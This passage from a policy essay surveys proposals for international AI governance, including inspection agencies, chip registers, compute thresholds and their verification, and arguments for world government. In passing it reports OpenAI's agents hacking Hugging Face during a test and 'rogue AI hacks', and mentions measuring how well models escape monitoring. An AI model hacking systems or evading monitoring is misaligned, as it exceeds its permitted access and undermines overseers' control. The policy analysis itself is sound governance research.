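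A narrower proposal, covering only nanotechnology, also failed. *A Framework Convention for Nanotechnology?* (Abbott, Marchant and Sylvester, 2011) called for governments to start negotiating as soon as possible. In a reply, Lynn Bergeson found the idea appealing but doubted that the necessary parties were ready to make the effort. Governments never negotiated the convention.

### Seven jobs for an AI body

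Proposals for AI vary much more in what the body would do. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reviews 49 proposals and sorts them by function.

| Function | Familiar example | What an AI version would do |
|---|---|---|
| Agree on the science | IPCC | Report on what AI can do and how dangerous it is |
| Agree on aims | G20, climate conferences | Negotiate shared principles |
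| Coordinate regulation | International Civil Aviation Organization | Set standards and help countries apply them |
| Enforce limits | International Atomic Energy Agency | Inspect, license or forbid |
| Respond to emergencies | Financial Stability Board | Warn of dangerous systems and organise a response |
| Do research together | CERN | Pool scientists and computers |
| Share benefits | Gavi | Give poorer countries access to AI |

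Proposals to enforce limits were especially common, while few people had written about emergencies. One of those few, a researcher named Gutierrez, suggested issuing alerts about dangerous AI systems, modelled on Interpol's "red notices", and creating a board to which developers could appeal. Another model is the nuclear accident treaty that governments adopted only five months after the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986. It requires a country to report an accident whose radiation could harm its neighbours. A similar duty for AI could have covered the test in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, if the treaty had included accidents that happen before a system is released.

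*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), written by a team that included academics and staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, proposed four institutions. A Commission on Frontier AI would establish what experts agreed on. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative would obtain or build advanced systems for countries that lacked them, and an AI Safety Project would give safety researchers computing power and access to companies' models.

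Ho and colleagues also warned that standards might not keep up with the technology, that systems shared for good purposes could be used for harm, and that a joint project might take safety researchers away from the companies that most needed them. Governments have since created a UN scientific panel that does much of the work proposed for the Commission, and the new Shanghai organisation, WAICO, plans to share technology. But no international body monitors AI companies, and no joint safety laboratory exists.

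### A scientific panel with access to the evidence

A scientific panel requires the least commitment from governments, so it can admit all of them. In 2018 France and Canada planned an intergovernmental panel on AI, which became the looser Global Partnership on AI. Luke Kemp and others suggested a full assessment every three years, with faster reports on urgent subjects. In 2023 Geoff Mulgan and others proposed a Global AI Observatory that would keep a database of incidents and a register of the most important systems, draft model laws and publish an annual report.

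These plans assume that governments will act once they agree on the facts, and that experts can establish the facts. The second assumption is doubtful for AI. The critic Roberts points out that the IPCC followed almost two decades of international assessments. Bak-Coleman and others add that climate researchers have plenty of data, whereas technology companies can withhold theirs.

The UN panel cannot examine unreleased models, and a second panel would have the same problem. A law requiring AI companies to show certain records to the panel's experts, passed in the countries where the companies are based, would help more than another founding treaty.

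### An inspection agency

Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI suggested in 2023 that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency. The new body would inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards and restrict how they released their models. António Guterres also supported the idea early on. The Elders, a group of former world leaders, wanted the General Assembly to ask the UN's International Law Commission to draft a treaty creating such a body.

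People mean different things by an "IAEA for AI". Simon Chesterman, a legal scholar in Singapore, wants an agency with only a few red lines, chiefly against weapons outside meaningful human control and systems nobody could contain. It would begin by writing safety standards, sharing information and learning to trace who was responsible for a rogue system. The campaign group PauseAI wants an agency that must approve every training run above a certain size before it starts. Any country could join either agency, but neither could do much without the United States and China.

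Critics say AI is too unlike nuclear energy. Common objections in the 43 works that Hatz reviewed are that software is harder to track than uranium, that private companies dominate AI, and that governments do not agree on the danger of AI as they did on the danger of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, answers the first objection by separating a finished model from the process of making it. A model is only a file, but training the largest ones requires huge data centres, vast amounts of electricity and specialised chips. Many steps in making those chips have only one to three suppliers worldwide, while each of the sensitive goods on the main nuclear export list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

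This is a good answer for training, but it does not help once someone has stolen or published a model, because others can copy the model at almost no cost, whereas a stolen warhead cannot be copied this way. Chips also give off no radiation, so inspectors would find it harder to detect a hidden data centre than Belfield's comparison with uranium suggests.

The IAEA's history also gives little reason to expect a strong agency soon. It adopted its first safeguards guidelines four years after its founding and took about another decade to settle its standard inspection agreement for members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Ian Stewart, a nuclear policy specialist, thinks a better model is the IAEA's advisory missions, in which outside experts assess how well a country protects its nuclear plants. Governments could begin such visits for AI without first agreeing on what inspectors may forbid.

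### Certified countries and the aviation model

Robert Trager, a political scientist at Oxford, and his colleagues have proposed an International AI Organization that would inspect governments rather than companies. As Maas and Villalobos summarise the plan, each country would have its own AI regulator, and the organization would certify that the regulator enforced common minimum standards. Members would put up trade barriers against uncertified countries and against goods whose supply chains used AI from those countries.

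In its first years the organisation would write the standards, certify countries that already had working regulators and offer to monitor companies for governments that could not do it themselves. Foreign inspectors would seldom need to enter a laboratory, so companies would have less reason to fear losing their secrets. The plan assumes that enough large markets would join to make exclusion costly, which is how the ozone treaty's trade limits worked.

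The model comes largely from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN specialised agency, sets safety standards and audits how well governments supervise their airlines. It cannot ground an aircraft, but governments can refuse entry to airlines from countries with poor supervision. The United States, for example, stops such airlines from opening new routes to its airports.

Aviation standards are easier to enforce than AI standards would be, because planes are visible and have to land somewhere. People can use an AI model over the internet or download it, and customs officers cannot tell whether a foreign factory used an uncertified model to design a car part. If AI becomes part of most production, banning everything made with uncertified AI would cut off most trade, as would banning everything made with fossil fuels. Members could enforce a narrower ban on uncertified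 models and the online services that run them. Aviation standards also draw on a century of crash investigations, and AI regulators do not yet have a comparable record.

### What is a "CERN for AI"?

Several plans for AI research bodies are named after CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, but they contradict each other. Philipp Slusallek, of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, wants an open laboratory in which data and knowledge flow freely. LAION, a German non-profit, asked the United States and its allies to build a shared facility with at least 100,000 advanced chips for open-source research. Charlotte Stix, an AI policy researcher, proposed a European headquarters with a network of laboratories that would do most of the work.

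Andrea Miotti, who campaigns for limits on advanced AI, has proposed a Multilateral AGI Consortium that would run the world's only advanced AI facility and release a discovery only after demonstrating that it was safe. Everyone else would have to stay below a limit on computing power. The proposal revives the central idea of the Acheson-Lilienthal plan, an international monopoly over the dangerous part of a technology.

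The comparison with CERN is strongest on cost. Particle accelerators became too expensive for a university and then for a small European country, so governments paid for them together. Frontier AI is also too expensive for universities, but the largest companies are already paying for it because they expect to profit, which nobody expected from particle accelerators. Public money would add more in safety research, where companies can keep less of the benefit.

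A joint AI safety laboratory like the one Ho and colleagues proposed would probably start by hiring researchers and negotiating access to companies' models, both of which could be difficult. Two critics of the idea, Kaushik and Korda, doubt that a large government project could work when safety researchers disagree about what they are trying to achieve. The Manhattan Project, by contrast, had one clear goal. This objection is stronger against a single programme than against a shared facility where several teams could try different approaches.

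The largest difference between CERN and a joint frontier AI project is secrecy. Physicists at CERN can publish their results without helping anyone's army, so political rivals have worked there together. Belfield thinks a joint frontier project between the United States and China is neither feasible nor desirable, because each could steal the other's work. He considers the F-35 fighter programme a better model, because the United States leads it while its allies share the cost and get limited access.

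### Four institutions fitted together

Belfield proposes the most complete design. It combines four institutions, including an allied laboratory, and uses access to advanced chips to hold them together.

| Institution | Who takes part | First steps | Later powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| National regulation | Countries with frontier developers | Companies give notice of the largest training runs | Approval before training and release |
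| International AI Agency | Probably the United States and its allies | National institutes test models together | Audits of data centres |
| Secure Chips Agreement | At least the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea | A register of advanced chips | No large sales to countries that fail the agency's standards |
| Joint frontier project | The United States, allies and leading companies | One shared data centre and one trained model | First claim on new chips, perhaps eventually the only claim |

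A Gulf state that wanted chips for a large data centre, for example, would first have to pass its own rules on frontier AI. The agency would check that the state enforced them, and the exporting countries would then allow the sale and record where the chips went. If the state later let a company train a model in secret, the exporters would refuse to sell it the next generation of chips. Its existing chips would keep working, but within a few years they would be too slow to compete at the frontier.

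The chip agreement could begin with very few participants. Belfield thinks reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough for a basic register. The controls would cover less than 1 percent of high-end chips, so they would not affect ordinary computers and phones.

Belfield ranks the joint project against a private one and a purely American one on seven qualities. The joint project comes first on five, including safety and legitimacy, second on security and last on feasibility. The rankings are Belfield's judgement, and they give feasibility no more weight than the other qualities, although a project has to be feasible before it can provide safety or legitimacy.

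The design assumes that progress will keep depending on ever more computing power. Belfield says the case for it would be much weaker if developers found far more efficient methods. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, matching a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $1 million in four years. Belfield wants the threshold for regulation to rise over time so that it covers only the largest training runs. But if a capability is dangerous, a rising threshold would soon exclude cheaper models that have it.

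US policy has also moved away from the plan since Belfield wrote it in September 2024. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order that required developers to report large training runs. Belfield expected the controls on chip exports to China to last because both American parties supported them, but in December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell one of its more powerful chips to approved Chinese customers. If the United States uses chips as a bargaining tool in trade talks, other countries cannot count on getting them in return for good regulation.

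China is the hardest problem. Belfield expects the agency to start without it, partly because of fears of espionage, and suggests that the joint project could later share some information with China and admit inspectors. He answers the charge that this is hostile by arguing that existing controls already cut China off, and that the chip agreement would at least give it a way to regain access.

That offer may not be enough. Hatz discusses RAND researchers who conclude from the Baruch Plan's failure that rivals will think it unfair to lock in one country's technological lead. Stafford and Trager argue that a country with no hope of catching up may accept a share of the technology instead of racing. Belfield's plan therefore depends on how far behind China believes it is, because exclusion gives China another reason to try to build its own chips if it thinks it can.

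### A framework convention

Singapore suggested a framework convention on AI in September 2026. In its first years, the convention would involve little more than shared aims and a regular conference. Specific duties would come later, so almost every country could join.

Robert Whitfield, a British campaigner for world federalism, had earlier proposed a UN framework convention with a protocol containing the first enforceable rules. An AI Global Authority would carry out inspections, especially of military AI, while a parliamentary assembly would supervise the system and a panel would advise it. Governments have so far kept military AI out of the UN's new panel and dialogue, so inspections of military AI would probably be among the last parts of the plan they accepted.

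The plan assumes that the later agreements will arrive in time. The ozone convention led to binding limits in two and a half years. The climate convention took five years to produce the Kyoto Protocol, which the largest emitter never joined. An AI convention would probably do better if it copied the ozone treaty's adjustment rule, which would let members tighten an existing limit, such as a cap on the size of training runs, without waiting for every parliament to ratify the change. A rule on a newly discovered dangerous capability would still need an amendment, as a new chemical does under the ozone treaty, unless negotiators made the adjustment rule broader. Members would have to agree on the rule at the start, since the climate convention's members have failed to agree on a voting rule for three decades.

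### A ban on superintelligence

Some campaigners think standards and inspections would regulate a disastrous AI race without stopping it. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

The following month the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, published a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to track AI chips and ban training runs above 10^24 operations. That is about a twentieth of what OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2022, by Belfield's figures. The treaty would also forbid research into more efficient training methods, which could let developers get the same result while staying under the limit.

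In its first years the coalition would have to find the world's large stocks of chips and bring them under supervision. The plan depends on the danger being great enough to justify giving up much of what better AI could offer, and on a limit on computing being able to stop superintelligence before anyone knew exactly what it looked like. Every country capable of building such a system would also have to agree, since one exception could defeat the plan. The institute's own researchers say the political will does not yet exist.

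Opponents object to the principle as well as the practicality. Kaushik and Korda compare indiscriminate regulation of AI to regulating the idea of nuclear fission. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, argues that central control over the most capable systems would favour the companies that already have them and criminals willing to steal them. A complete halt would address part of Howard's criticism, because no company could keep building systems that others may not. However, a ban with an exception for one official laboratory, as in Miotti's plan, would concentrate power even further.

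### One centre or many?

The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being* (2025) calls for a system centred on the UN. The conference is based in Beijing, and researchers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Cambridge led the work. They argue that national rules cannot contain a technology that crosses borders, and that scattered initiatives leave many countries without a say. They also criticise export controls, which Belfield's design depends on.

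They cite the rise in documented AI incidents, from about 400 in 2019 to over 7,900 in 2024, as evidence of urgency. The figures come from an OECD monitor that collects news reports, so some of the rise probably reflects greater use of AI and more press coverage. The argument about representation is stronger, because countries that had no part in writing the rules will have less reason to follow them, and developers could use data centres there to avoid controls elsewhere.

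Many of the scholars in Hatz's review expect or prefer several overlapping bodies. Maas and Villalobos write that universal bodies tend to be slow and may agree only on what the least willing member accepts. Smaller groups can go further, but rules made by a group that leaves out China may not cover much of the danger.

The functions need different members, which favours several bodies. A scientific panel and a duty to report accidents would benefit from including every country, while a chip register could start with five countries. Limits on training need a single minimum standard that both the United States and China accept, whether or not the UN runs the agency that applies it. Competing standards from several bodies would be dangerous because developers could move to wherever the rules were weakest.

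Maas and Villalobos cite research which found that American and Chinese specialists readily work together on technical AI standards, while their governments are much less willing to cooperate on ethical ones. The specialists could begin with a shared test for one dangerous AI capability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, before anyone has agreed where to put an AI agency.

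## Could an international AI agency check that states and companies comply?

An international agency could track AI chips and large data centres fairly easily, but would find it harder to work out what a company was using its chips for. It would also have to keep revising its rules, because developers need less computing power each year to build a model of a given ability.

### What an agency could observe

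*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the checks in eight proposed AI agreements. It divides the work of checking into tracking new chips, finding existing ones, and making sure that chips in monitored data centres do only what the agreement permits. Seven of the eight proposals would send inspectors to data centres, and seven would keep a register of where chips are.

New chips are the easiest thing for an agency to track. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a few factories could record each chip's serial number and follow the chip to a data centre.

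Existing chips are harder to find. The research group Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them, but it matched only 15 percent to a particular site. Epoch looked only for large sites and used public sources, so an agency with sales records and official declarations should do better. Satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but smaller ones look much like ordinary buildings.

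Electricity records can show that a large cluster is running, but Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that they cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as a climate simulation. Software that also uses data on network traffic and chip activity has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy, but only where operators cooperated.

Governments depend on what companies report about the training runs themselves. Ansari found that the EU, Britain and the United States all lacked an independent technical way to check those reports. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, makes companies disclose how they manage risks and lets public bodies check their claims. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) recommends developing this approach further. An international agency could collect such disclosures, but its information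 would have the same gaps. The California law did not cover the hacking by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026, according to Pho's *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026).

National institutes already test finished models when companies let them. A test can prove that a model has a dangerous ability, but a model that doesn't show the ability during the test might still show it with better instructions or tools.

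Employees may know about a training run that satellites could not detect, and five of the eight proposals would protect whistleblowers. An agency could keep their names secret, but only national law can protect them from dismissal or prosecution, and that protection may be narrow. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to the California law reduced the range of people it protects.

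### One inspection, from declaration to finding

No agency has yet inspected a data centre in this way, but the proposals suggest how it could work. For example, a state might declare a site with 20,000 advanced chips.

1. The state gives the agency the owner's name, the chips' serial numbers, the site's power supply and the training runs that the owner plans.
2. The agency compares this declaration with the manufacturers' sales records. If they sold the owner 21,000 chips, the state has to explain where the other 1,000 are.
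3. Inspectors visit and look for a random sample of the listed chips. If 5 percent were missing, a sample of 100 would include at least one missing chip 99.4 percent of the time (1 − 0.95^100).
4. The inspectors install cameras and monitor the gates, so that they will know if anyone adds or removes chips between visits.
5. The company reports how it used the chips. If each performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the site can do about 6.2 × 10^25 in 90 days. If the company reports one training run of 4.1 × 10^25, the agency asks about the remaining 2.1 × 10^25, which may have gone to serving customers.
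6. The company repeats a few randomly chosen parts of the run while inspectors watch. If the results match those it saved the first time, its report is probably accurate.
7. The inspectors tell the agency's board whether the declaration is consistent, incomplete or false. The state can reply before the board makes a finding.

The calculation in the fifth step resembles the way nuclear inspectors account for plutonium, and in both, an error in an estimate can hide a large amount. A chip's useful speed varies with the task, so the agency would have to estimate it. If that estimate were wrong by 10 percent, the agency could miss about 6 × 10^24 operations at this site every 90 days.

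### Which methods are ready

| Method | What inspectors learn | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing records | Who used how many chips, and for how long | Usable now |
| Power monitoring | Whether a large cluster is running | Usable now, but imprecise |
| Joint monitoring of gates and fences | Whether chips enter or leave | Less than two years |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Who is renting large amounts of computing | Needs engineering, but no basic research |
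| Meters inside chips | How many operations each chip has performed | Needs research, with no working prototype |

The estimate for gates and fences comes from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025), which cites the START nuclear arms treaty of 1991. That treaty let American and Soviet inspectors continuously monitor the gates of certain missile factories. The other ratings come from Ansari's review of 20 hardware methods, in which the methods a treaty most needs were the least developed.

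Meters inside chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. If work began now, they would not be in wide use before mid-2032. Ansari warns that chip production may no longer be so concentrated by then. However, the meters would not need to be tamper-proof as long as tampering left traces, as it does with the seals that nuclear inspectors use.

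Researchers are also looking for methods that do not require new chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all the data that enters and leaves a cluster, without relying on a processor that both sides trust. Inspectors would still have to work out from the record what the cluster had computed. Belfield describes a simpler check, in which an auditor sends coded questions to randomly chosen chips. A chip that responds late may be busy with an unreported training run, and the auditor learns nothing about the content of its work.

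A treaty could also make forbidden work physically difficult. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would allow inspectors to limit how fast chips exchange data. The chips could then run existing models but would be much less useful for training large new ones.

### A limit that covers less each year

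Most of these checks are meant to enforce a limit on the number of operations used to train a model. Regulators chose this measure because they can apply it before training starts, whereas a model's abilities often become clear only after training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's law applies to models trained with more than 10^26.

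Compliance is difficult to check because training methods improve, which reduces the computing needed to reach a given level of ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that the computing needed falls about sixfold a year. The study measured how much additional computing raised test scores within families of Llama models, each of which Meta had trained by a single method. The scores of leading models had risen faster than their computing alone would predict, and the study attributed the rest of the rise to better methods. On the study's scale, each unit increase in the natural logarithm of computing adds 0.168 to a model's score, and better methods add 0.297 a year. The computing needed therefore falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

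This figure is very uncertain because it depends on only three families of models, which give results from 1 to 50. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a range of two to six, and one of the estimates collected in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) is 3.2. The table shows how each rate would change the computation needed for a capability that takes 10^26 operations today.

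| Yearly improvement | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| 3.2 times | 3.1 × 10^25 | 9.8 × 10^24 | 3.1 × 10^24 |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

At the sixfold rate, the compute needed for the capability would fall below the EU's threshold in about 15 months and below the draft treaty's much stricter limit of 10^24 in just over two and a half years. The draft treaty's ban on efficiency research would be hard to monitor, because such research needs far fewer chips than training a frontier model does. Two of the eight proposals would track where AI researchers work.

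A limit of 10^26 already misses many leading models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), says that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used less than that, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan adds that public estimates of their training compute have usually been too high, so outsiders could not tell whether a model exceeded the limit. A reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that "most" allows for exceptions, and Anthropic's largest models may well have used more.

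To keep covering the same capability, an agency would have to lower its limit every year, so its rules would apply to smaller and smaller sites. A data centre with 10,000 H100 chips is about the smallest that satellites can reliably detect. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, it would need more than nine months to perform 10^26 operations, but only eight days to perform 2.8 × 10^24. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for undeclared sites is the first part of the system to fail as the limit falls.

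Smaller operators may not get the full benefit of better methods, though. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that past improvements helped large training runs far more than small ones. This is only weak reassurance, because the small runs it measured were many orders of magnitude below any treaty limit.

Tracking new chips does not depend on the limit in the same way, because an agency would follow every advanced chip regardless of what its owner planned to train. Once tracking worked, inspectors would have to search only for chips that already existed when the agreement began. Governments therefore have a strong reason to start a register of chips before they agree on what to forbid, because every year of delay adds chips that inspectors will later have to find.

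### What could replace the limit on operations

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Companies would promise not to cross each limit until they could better understand and monitor their models. A company could not get around such a limit by training more efficiently, because loss measures the result of training rather than the effort put into it.

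Pretraining loss doesn't measure what models learn in the later stage of training, when they learn by trial and error to write code or solve problems. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* gives examples from Kaplan's data. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model but scored 137 against o3's 149. If a treaty limited only pretraining loss, developers would have a reason to put more effort into the later stage. Companies also measure loss on different texts, so an agency would first have to give them all the same text.

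Kaplan prefers to combine measures of what finished models can do, how well they can escape monitoring, and how much of the work on new AI systems is done by AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes reporting how a company divides its computing between different uses. These measures track the danger more closely than a count of operations does, but inspectors would need access to the company to obtain any of them. Tests of a finished model also come too late to prevent its training.

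An agency could instead choose companies by how many advanced chips they control, and examine all their most capable models. It could also use a computing limit to identify unusually large training runs elsewhere. The agency could still miss a small company with an unusually efficient method, but it would no longer treat a leading model as harmless because it took little computing to train.

### Company and military secrets

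Inspectors who see enough to judge an AI company will also see things its competitors want. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had extensive access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could "accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which ones depended on the removed evidence.

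That may satisfy readers who trust METR, but a rival government would have little reason to trust it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wants every frontier company to give outside evaluators continuing access like that of employees, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. Anthropic has promised to do this. But Amodei treats cooperation with authoritarian governments as a separate step and warns that their compliance would be difficult to verify. The United States would be very unlikely to give Chinese inspectors an employee's access to Anthropic.

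It would be easier to divide the work between international inspectors and national institutes. The inspectors could count chips and watch facility gates without learning much about any model, while each country's institute examined the models. Other countries could supply some of the tests and receive only the scores. An institute might still be lenient with a company its government wanted to protect, so foreign experts would need to watch at least some of the testing.

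The tests should also take place on the company's own computers, because an agency that kept copies of models would create another place to steal them from. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company's security was likely to stop organised cybercriminals.

Military sites are even harder to check. The draft treaty would adapt its checks to how sensitive a site is and how likely it is to be used for AI. Any exemption would have to be very small, because even one percent of the world's frontier chips is about 200,000, twenty times as many as the 10,000-chip site in the earlier example. At a minimum, inspectors would need to count the chips going into an exempt site and confirm that they stayed there.

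### What should follow a violation

Many discrepancies would probably be honest mistakes, so the agency should first ask for an explanation and set a deadline for it. Belfield proposes that regulators halt any training run that breaks the rules and penalise the developer and the data centre according to how much each was to blame. In an emergency, the operator of a monitored site could cut power to all its chips from one place. Four of the eight proposals also include an off switch built into the hardware.

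These measures work against a company if its government cooperates. If the government itself is responsible for the violation, the agency can only report it to other members, which can impose sanctions or stop selling chips to that country.

Diplomacy may also be too slow. A training run can finish within months, and the result is a file that its owner can copy and hide. Members would do better to agree on the first penalty in advance. For example, if a state kept inspectors out for 30 days, chip deliveries to it could stop automatically unless members voted to continue them. The 2015 Iran agreement provided for sanctions to return in much the same way. This penalty would put real pressure on most countries, but it would do little to the United States, whose companies design most of the chips, and its effect on China would shrink as China learned to make better chips.

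## How much power should a global body have?

A body that could hold even the United States and China to an agreement would need far more power than any international organisation has had. Some people have wanted such a body since 1945, while others think it would be more dangerous than most of the risks it could reduce.

### World government after 1945

Albert Einstein argued in 1945 that the United States should hand the secret of the bomb to a world government, which it would found with Britain and the Soviet Union. He admitted that such a government might become a tyranny, but he feared another war more. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted an international government with a monopoly on major weapons. For a few years in the late 1940s, he thought the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war if it refused international control. In 1949, more than 100 members of the US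 House of Representatives sponsored a resolution that would have made world federation an aim of American foreign policy.

The American lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn wrote the most detailed plan, *World Peace Through World Law* (1958), which revised the UN Charter article by article. All countries would disarm completely, in stages and under inspection, while the UN built up its own standing force. No country would have a veto. The most populous countries would have 30 seats each in the General Assembly and the smallest would have one. Clark and Sohn limited the UN's role to preventing war and added a bill of rights to protect people from the UN itself.

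Craig explains in *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma* why such plans failed during the Cold War. Bombs are easy to hide, so neither superpower would disarm unless some authority could reliably stop the other from cheating. The American military chiefs said in 1946 that even a "99% guarantee" would not be enough. But neither would submit to an authority it did not control. Hans Morgenthau, a leading scholar of international relations, had concluded by 1960 that only a world state could remove the danger of nuclear war. He also thought the superpowers would have to settle their political rivalry first.

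Craig agrees with Morgenthau about the goal. A world government that left some states with nuclear weapons could not make those states obey its laws, and might end up fighting them.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom extends the argument from nuclear weapons to any future technology. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. We can't put a ball back, and Bostrom thinks we have avoided a black one only by luck.

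His main example is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Physicists could not have known in advance that real bombs would need materials that are very hard to make.

The hypothesis holds that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

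- states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from committing serious crimes;
- the world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake;
- people and governments have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's people, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He describes four ways it could happen.

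| What goes wrong | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|
| Individuals can easily cause mass destruction | Bombs made from glass, metal and a battery |
| Powerful states gain from using a devastating weapon | A nuclear first strike that leaves the enemy unable to retaliate |
| Very many people gain from doing a little damage each | Global warming several times more severe than ours |
| A technology has a danger that nobody noticed | A physics experiment that destroys the planet |

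Bostrom considers four ways to make such a world safe. The first is to stop technological development, but he thinks a complete halt would be unrealistic and itself a catastrophe. Slowing only the most dangerous research would help, mostly by buying time.

The second is to change people's motives. He estimates that halving the number of people willing to destroy civilisation would cut the risk from easy weapons by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows how many such people a new weapon would require. If the number required could be anywhere from one to a thousand, with each factor of ten equally likely, halving the number of willing people would make a difference in only about a tenth of cases.

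That leaves much stronger policing within states and much stronger governance among them. Policing would deal with threats from individuals, and global governance would stop states from attacking each other or letting pollution build up. Some dangers would need both. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, any country that refused to watch its citizens closely enough would endanger the rest, and somebody would have to force it to do so.

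To show how far such power might go, Bostrom imagines a world in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and AI alerts the police to suspicious behaviour. He calculates that at about $140 a person each year, the system would cost less than 1 percent of world output. A vulnerability might leave governments only days to respond, so they would have to build the system beforehand, though they could keep it mostly switched off.

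Huemer (2020) similarly argues that as technology advances, people can produce larger effects at lower cost, and can use the same tools to do harm. Until now, only governments have been able to kill more than a few thousand people at once.

### How far the argument goes

Bostrom calls it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks nobody should be confident that it is false. He also leaves open whether the benefits of surveillance and global governance would outweigh their dangers.

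Bostrom's solution is demanding. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use a weapon of mass destruction whatever the penalty. One in a million is 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion. If police stopped 99.9 percent of them, eight would succeed. Civilisation could survive the loss of eight cities, but probably not eight pathogen releases that could each kill billions. If the same system wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand, it would flag 8 million people, or a thousand for every real plotter.

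The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that defences will not keep up. Bostrom accepts that a period of vulnerability can end when protection becomes affordable. Better vaccines, air filters and DNA screening might shorten that period or prevent it. He suggests starting with limited measures, such as background checks in some laboratories, but warns that they would cover only some of the dangers.

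The argument also supports only a reliable way to prevent the few worst outcomes, not a general world government. A body could have that ability without any power over tax, trade or schools. But the argument doesn't require the body to be legitimate. Bostrom notes that, under the hypothesis, one superpower strong enough to impose its will in an emergency would be enough.

### Is a world government coming anyway?

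Jebari and Adler (2025), in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, argue that a world system of governance is likely if humanity survives long enough. They use the term for institutions that make war between states much less likely, settle disputes with accepted authority and greatly ease cooperation. Such a system could be a single state or a close union like the EU.

They find support in three schools of thought about international relations. Realists think states put security first because no authority stands above them. One of them, James Burnham, predicted in 1947 that nuclear weapons would lead to either the destruction of civilisation or a world empire. Constructivists stress ideas and identities. Alexander Wendt, the best known of them, argues that people and nations want others to recognise them as equals, and that only a world state can guarantee this. He guesses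 that one will emerge within about 200 years. Liberals expect trade, democracy and shared institutions to bind countries together until war becomes almost impossible.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the schools predict different things, each for reasons the others reject. John Mearsheimer, also a realist, thinks oceans prevent any one state from dominating the world and strong states use institutions for their own ends. Jebari and Adler answer that modern forces can cross oceans more easily, but they set aside his point about institutions. They also point out that trade grew from about 25 percent of world output in 1972 to 63 percent in 2022. The American withdrawals of 2026 show that governments can reverse such integration.

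Even if Wendt is right, a world state may come too late. Jebari and Adler cite Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of extinction or irreversible collapse this century. If the risk stayed that high, the chance of such a catastrophe within 200 years would be about 31 percent (1 − 5/6 × 5/6).

### A tyranny with no rivals

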